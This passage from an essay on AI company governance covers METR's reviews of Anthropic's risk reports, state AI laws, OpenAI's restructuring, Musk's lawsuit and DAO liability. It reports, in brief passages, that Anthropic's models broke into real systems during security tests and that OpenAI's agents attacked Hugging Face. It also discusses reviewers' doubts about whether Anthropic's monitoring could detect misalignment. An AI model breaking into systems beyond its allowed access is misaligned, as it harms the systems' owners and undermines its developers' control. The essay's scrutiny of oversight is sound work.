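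The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Two of those companies have controlling bodies that are supposed to resist such changes. A trust or foundation can't be relied on to produce openness by itself, so the charter should include specific duties to publish.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

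An index can count what a company publishes, but finding out what it left out requires access to internal information. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, had such access when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the claim that the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions was low. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or blacked out parts of it, but did neither.

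They thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too reassured, and could have learned this only from someone who had read both.

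On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff greater access to its internal systems, nearly matching that of its own risk team. It also gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can still remove confidential information, but METR may disclose the removal and whether it affected the findings.

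Anthropic soon used that right on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

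Anthropic's reason is good, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could spread the danger under review. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding material that is merely embarrassing, and the public has to trust METR to tell the difference.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR does not deserve that trust. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that a financial auditor with such ties would count as independent. He also points out that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

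Two of METR's reviews partly answer this criticism. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended registration statement that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected, not on what it had observed in current models.

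Outside scrutiny can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It missed a fourth case, from January 2026, which its staff found in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious.

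Gyges's point about revocable access is still valid. Anthropic could address it by giving METR a multi-year contract that only the trustees can end. The trustees could also receive METR's unredacted findings, since they have no competing model whose development the findings could speed up.

Ordinary companies accept such reviews too. Google and Meta took part alongside Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

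### What the law requires

Three US states have turned some voluntary promises about models into legal duties. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits of such developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

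In California, companies report incidents to the state's emergency office, which will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. The 15-day deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, so a company that searches poorly can report an incident months after it happened without breaking the rule. Anthropic took about seven months to find its fourth break-in.

A developer also writes its own framework. Anthropic keeps a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its better-known safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin, who calls the framework weaker and objects that it has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Dario Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because a company that risked a fine for every ambitious promise would make fewer. But readers should check which of the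 two documents contains a promise before they treat it as enforceable. Illinois's audits may help, if the auditors test what a company does and not only whether its paperwork is complete.

SB 53 makes it harder for developers to use exit agreements like OpenAI's. It forbids them to stop certain employees from warning the authorities about catastrophic dangers. This protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer in another department who notices something alarming may be less protected.

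These laws mostly concern models. Securities law is more useful for learning about control, though it applies in full only to companies that sell shares to the public. A listed company must announce a director's departure within four business days and report large dealings with its directors and executives every year. Its executives can also face lawsuits for misleading investors. If another of the trust's directors left Anthropic, the public would know within a week. But the four-day rule does not cover trustees, so the trust should promise to announce trustees' departures just as quickly.

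### What a public ledger shows

When token holders in a decentralised network vote on a blockchain, anyone can see which wallets voted, when, with how many tokens and for which side. A listed company normally publishes only the totals. The blockchain also records large transfers, which let outsiders trace Ocean Protocol's tokens to an exchange.

But one person can own many wallets. Suppose one person owns all forty one-token wallets in the earlier example. The ledger would look the same, yet that person would be the largest holder, with 40 of the 100 tokens, and would need only the support of the holder of 30 to win every vote. The concentration index would rise from 0.129 to 0.285, equivalent to three or four equal holders instead of eight.

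A ledger does not record private agreements either. Someone can borrow tokens shortly before a vote and return them afterwards, and outsiders can see both transfers but not their purpose. Public voting makes bribery easier, because the briber can check that the voter voted as agreed. Some networks hold their votes on a separate website, and a few people with keys then carry out the result, so the ledger may record only what the key holders did.

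Bittensor's ledger is similarly limited, since it records that the foundation's keys approved an upgrade but not who persuaded the key holders. At Anthropic, by contrast, the public knows the trustees' names and careers but rarely learns how they voted.

A ledger also contains little about whether a model is safe, and neither index covers Bittensor. A network could require the owner of any subnet that trains a large model to publish test results before receiving rewards. It could also ask anyone who votes with more than 5% of the tokens to give their name and declare any borrowed tokens, much as US law requires large shareholders in listed companies to identify themselves. Voters could evade this rule as easily as a cap on stake by splitting their tokens among wallets, so the network would need to penalise those it caught, for example by taking away their votes.

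## Who can enforce the mission and who can change the rules

Almost no one can sue OpenAI for ignoring its mission to benefit all of humanity. US courts hear a case only from someone with standing, meaning a legally recognised stake in the dispute. A general interest in AI going well does not count. Enforcement therefore depends on a few people, some of whom have little reason to act.

| Who can act | Against whom | Main weakness |
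|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | A charity and its directors | Limited staff and other political priorities |
| A director of the charity | The other directors | Probably loses the right on leaving the board |
| Shareholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) | The company's directors | Most of them want higher returns |
| Enforcers named in a purpose trust | The trustees | May be the company that the trust oversees |
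| Donors | The charity | Usually have no standing once they have given |
| Members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) | One another | May owe the organisation's debts themselves |

### Why charity cases fall to the states

Usually, only fellow directors and the state attorney general can challenge a nonprofit's directors in court (ProMarket, 2024). This protects charities from spending their money on lawsuits by anyone with a grievance. It also means a busy public official may be the only outsider who can act. The OpenAI directors who resigned in November 2023 probably gave up their right to sue when they left.

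California law also lets a few others enforce the mission, including relators, meaning anyone the attorney general authorises to sue in the state's place. A relator can supply the lawyers and money that a state office lacks.

Two states could act against OpenAI's nonprofit: Delaware, because OpenAI had incorporated there, and California, because its law also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there. Attorneys general can demand documents and ask a court to block a transaction, recover assets or remove directors.

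### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Critics told The Markup (2025) that the plan would set a dangerous precedent, because other startups could use a charity's tax advantages until they were ready to make money.

California charities were most concerned about the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. In a petition to the attorney general, they argued that the law required all of these assets to be used for charitable purposes, and that OpenAI had been violating this requirement for years. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* argued that the attorney general could make OpenAI transfer billions of dollars to independent nonprofits. It cited the California Wellness Foundation, which exists because earlier attorneys general insisted on similar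 protection for the public.

Former OpenAI employees cared more about the nonprofit keeping control than about the price it would get for giving it up. In April 2025, twelve of them asked the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit to consider their view that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission. The two aims could conflict, because a charity that sold its control for a full price would have had a lot of money to give away but no say over OpenAI's models.

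None of these objectors could stop the plan. Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* identified California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, as the two officials who almost certainly had standing. In May 2025, after discussions with both, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In a letter to Bonta that month defending the revised plan, OpenAI (2025) argued that its structure had to change because it faced intense competition from companies pursuing private gain.

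OpenAI's fundraising gave the states leverage. Because of SoftBank's deadline at the end of 2025, even a lawsuit that a state eventually lost might have cost OpenAI billions of dollars. The objectors supplied legal arguments and made it politically harder for the attorneys general to do nothing. The negotiations were private, so it is impossible to tell how much each group contributed.

The states had reasons to settle too. A trial would have been slow, and a loss would have left them with no conditions. California also gains from having OpenAI there. LAist notes that the AI boom has brought a surge of money into the state's treasury. The first term of California's agreement keeps both headquarters in the state, which has no obvious benefit for the rest of humanity.

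By October 2025, when both states said they would not object, the pressure had preserved the nonprofit's power to choose the company's directors and added a duty to put the mission first on safety matters. But the cap on investors' profits was gone, and the two boards were almost identical. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had urged the states to reject even the revised plan, arguing that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit since at least November 2023. SoftBank's finance chief had said that "nothing has really changed" for SoftBank after the May reversal.

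Ellen Aprill, the tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did. But she added that, with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Public pressure had the most effect on the terms that were easiest to explain, such as who controls the company, and much less on who would sit on the boards.

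### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its mission as a donor. He sued in a state court in February 2024, withdrew that case and filed another in federal court in August. Fortune (2024) reported that the second suit raised the number of alleged offences from four to 14.

Donors to a charity usually have little recourse after they give. Musk therefore argued that his gifts came with conditions that created a charitable trust, which he could ask a court to enforce. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he said the conditions were that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

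In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she called whether a trust existed "a toss-up" and pointed to evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. But she also said the balance would "certainly tip" towards Musk if there was a trust, according to Fortune (2025).

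OpenAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) asked the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit to decide four claims without a trial: breach of charitable trust, constructive fraud, fraud and unjust enrichment. She refused in January 2026. She also rejected the argument that Musk had no standing because he had donated through an intermediary.

On 18 May 2026, a nine-member jury in Oakland took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reports. The jury was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case. The jurors answered only questions about the time limit, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped it do so, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival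 should count against him.

Musk had sought $134 billion, according to The Decoder (2026). He had also asked for Sam Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. He called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the time limit was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

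OpenAI can't fairly claim that the verdict cleared it of abandoning its mission. The January ruling is more useful to other donors than the verdict, because it shows that someone who attached conditions to a gift may get a trial even without an ordinary written gift agreement. A careful donor would still put the conditions in writing, along with a right to sue, and would act soon after a doubtful change, since waiting to see how it turns out can use up the time allowed for suing.

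Some campaigners want to give donors more power. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* describes a model bill, introduced in several states, that would let donors sue to enforce their intentions. But donors can have other motives for suing. Musk owned a competitor and led an unsolicited $97 billion bid for control of OpenAI. Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the state declined to join his case and that his lawyer replied that the attorney general had misunderstood the bid.

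An enforcer with selfish motives can still reveal useful facts. The trial produced sworn evidence that no regulator had published, including Zico Kolter's account of the safety committee's two delays.

### California's continuing investigation

Under the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, a San Francisco court resolves disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The attorney general's decision not to object to OpenAI's restructuring also depended on the company having given him accurate and complete information. If OpenAI withheld something important, he could argue that he is free to challenge it.

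But the agreement sets no penalty for a breach, and members of the public are not parties to it. They also struggle to tell whether OpenAI is complying. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments and found OpenAI compliant with five. It presumed compliance with another eight only because no public evidence suggested a breach. The other seven were in doubt, partly met or not yet due.

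EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of nonprofit and labour groups to which Catherine Bracy and Orson Aguilar belong, asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the agreement. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition argued that evidence from Musk's trial suggested OpenAI had withheld important facts. It wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before any stock market listing and a review of whether the Foundation's board was independent enough. Revisiting the deal would be disruptive because investors have relied on it, but the state could commission a valuation without undoing the deal.

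In June, Bonta's office refused to give WIRED its recent communications with OpenAI, citing laws that protect investigative and certain other files, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*. In July, Bracy and Aguilar wrote that the office had confirmed an ongoing investigation when it replied to their own records request. In August, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and he served a subpoena in late September.

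California sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in mid-November. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and of being a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. No court has ruled on these allegations.

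The complaint casts doubt on how well the 2025 agreement works. OpenAI had promised Bonta's office regular meetings and timely information about its operations. Yet the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI may have legal objections to handing over more, but the meetings are of limited use if the regulator can't get documents.

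States can act against dangerous conduct without a mission to enforce, because public nuisance and deception claims could apply even to a company with no charitable owner. Florida's attorney general also named the Foundation in a June suit that relies on consumer protection and similar law. Because of OpenAI's structure, California could also ask whether the Foundation's directors neglected their charitable duties. If a court made the Foundation pay damages, however, the money would come from assets meant for the public.

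### What investors were asked to know

In July 2026, EyesOnOpenAI asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions to it. The coalition wanted OpenAI to disclose each risk in its governance and how much that risk could cost investors. Bracy and Aguilar argued that disclosure was especially important because no charity of this kind had ever taken public a company it controlled, and because the SEC was proposing lighter disclosure rules for the most valuable listings.

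Ten state attorneys general had already written to the SEC in May. They were worried about Altman's personal investments in companies that did business with OpenAI, and about state pension funds that might have to buy OpenAI's shares through index funds, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

The SEC protects investors, so it can make OpenAI describe its mission but not follow it. Disclosure could still help the mission, because buyers will find it harder to challenge the Foundation in court for stopping a profitable model if the prospectus clearly warned them that it may do so. The same warning might lower the share price, which gives OpenAI a reason to make it vague.

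### Shareholders and the enforcers of a trust

Anthropic's listing allowed shareholders with much smaller stakes to sue over its public benefit. Before the listing, plaintiffs needed 2% of the company, worth about $30 billion at the listing valuation. They now need shares worth $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the listing price, which a small fund or a group of employees could hold.

Winning would be much harder, because under the Delaware ruling of July 2026 shareholders would probably need evidence that the board had ignored the mission altogether. The lower threshold also helps investors who think the board is too cautious. They could argue that the board had given their financial interests too little weight.

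Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can be enforced by the company and certain long-standing shareholders. They have good reason to sue trustees who are reckless with the company, but little reason to sue trustees who are too friendly with management. State attorneys general probably can't step in as easily as they can at OpenAI, because their special powers concern charities. Bonta's team is "looking very closely" at both companies, according to Cheng (2026) in *Rob Bonta*, but Anthropic has no charitable controlling body for him to supervise.

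A designer could name an outside enforcer in the trust agreement, such as a university or a nonprofit that takes no money from the company. The enforcer would need the right to see the trustees' records and a fixed budget for lawyers. To keep it from acting as a second set of trustees, the agreement could let it sue only when trustees broke a procedure or ignored the trust's purpose, not because it disliked the directors they chose.

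### When the members of a DAO are liable

Members of a DAO can sue, but they can also be sued. If a DAO has not registered as a company or another legal entity, a US court may treat it as a general partnership, the default form for people who run a business together. Each partner is personally liable for all the partnership's debts. If such a DAO owed $10 million, someone with one of its 100 tokens could face a claim for the whole sum and would have to recover the other members' shares from them.

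In 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let victims of a theft from the bZx trading system pursue claims against people who held its governance tokens, because the victims had plausibly alleged that the holders were partners. The same year, another federal judge ordered bZx's successor, Ooki DAO, to pay a penalty of about $644,000 and shut its website, after nobody appeared to defend the DAO. The regulator in that case had argued that anyone who voted with the tokens was a member.

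The third case concerned Lido DAO, which runs a service for cryptocurrency investors. In November 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco let a man who had lost money on Lido's tokens sue three venture firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and Paradigm, as partners in Lido. He alleged that they had helped run it. The judge dismissed the claims against a fourth investor because the allegations were too thin. None of the three rulings made an ordinary token holder pay, but they show that token holders could be held liable, especially large holders who take part in decisions.

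That gives people a reason not to vote in organisations where turnout is already low. A 2024 Wyoming law offers a remedy by letting a DAO with at least 100 members become a nonprofit association, whose members are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. Uniswap's token holders voted to adopt this form in 2025. An AI network that wants its members to oversee it should adopt it before the first vote. Holders of Bittensor's token probably face less risk, since they have no vote on the network's rules.

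Members have few ways to enforce a DAO's mission. Software can carry out some votes automatically, but a court can't easily order anonymous people to honour a promise that nobody wrote into the code. Unhappy members can usually sell their tokens, or copy the software and start again elsewhere, which is easier than suing but doesn't enforce the mission on the original network.

### How hard should the rules be to change?

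A company can trade away mission protections that are easy to amend. xAI dropped its benefit status 13 months after adopting it, and OpenAI's nonprofit gave up the profit cap when investors wanted ordinary shares. But founders make mistakes, and those mistakes become permanent if nobody can amend the structure. The Carl Zeiss Foundation, for example, may never sell its shares in Zeiss, even for a good reason.

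The usual compromise is to require several groups to agree. Suppose each group would approve 80% of good changes and 30% of harmful ones. If three groups must all agree, and each decides independently, about 51% of good changes pass (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and about 3% of harmful ones (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Requiring all three to agree blocks nearly all the harmful changes, but also about half of the good ones.

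A charter could make the rule on who appoints the directors very hard to amend, because losing control to investors may be irreversible. But the details of safety testing need to change as models do, so the charter could let independent directors update them, as long as the directors publish each change and their reasons.

The calculation works only if the groups are independent. At OpenAI, requiring both boards to approve a change adds little protection, because most directors sit on both. The 21 days' notice that the Foundation must give California adds more, because it involves someone OpenAI did not choose. Anthropic's override threshold protects the trust less if the founders' special votes count towards it.

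Some promises are hard to enforce strictly but risky to leave to a company's discretion. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that it must keep publishing, commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has given little public indication of how it now views this promise. If the promise were strictly binding, a judge might have to decide which rival deserved help, but if OpenAI could drop it at will, it would probably do so just when keeping it would hurt its business. OpenAI could instead write the promise into its corporate charter and let directors who own no shares in the company decide when it applies.

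Another way to correct mistakes is to allow changes with outside approval, such as the official consent that Danish foundations need. American courts can similarly adjust a charitable trust's purpose if it becomes impossible or impractical to carry out, while staying close to what the founder intended. A PBC has no such official, but its charter could name an independent arbitrator, so that investors who wanted a change would have to persuade someone with nothing to gain from it.

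A charter also needs a rule for what happens if its controlling body stops functioning. Trustees who choose their own successors can resign together, fall out or leave seats empty. If seats stay empty for more than 90 days, a court or a named outside institution could fill them, so that neither management nor investors choose their own overseers.
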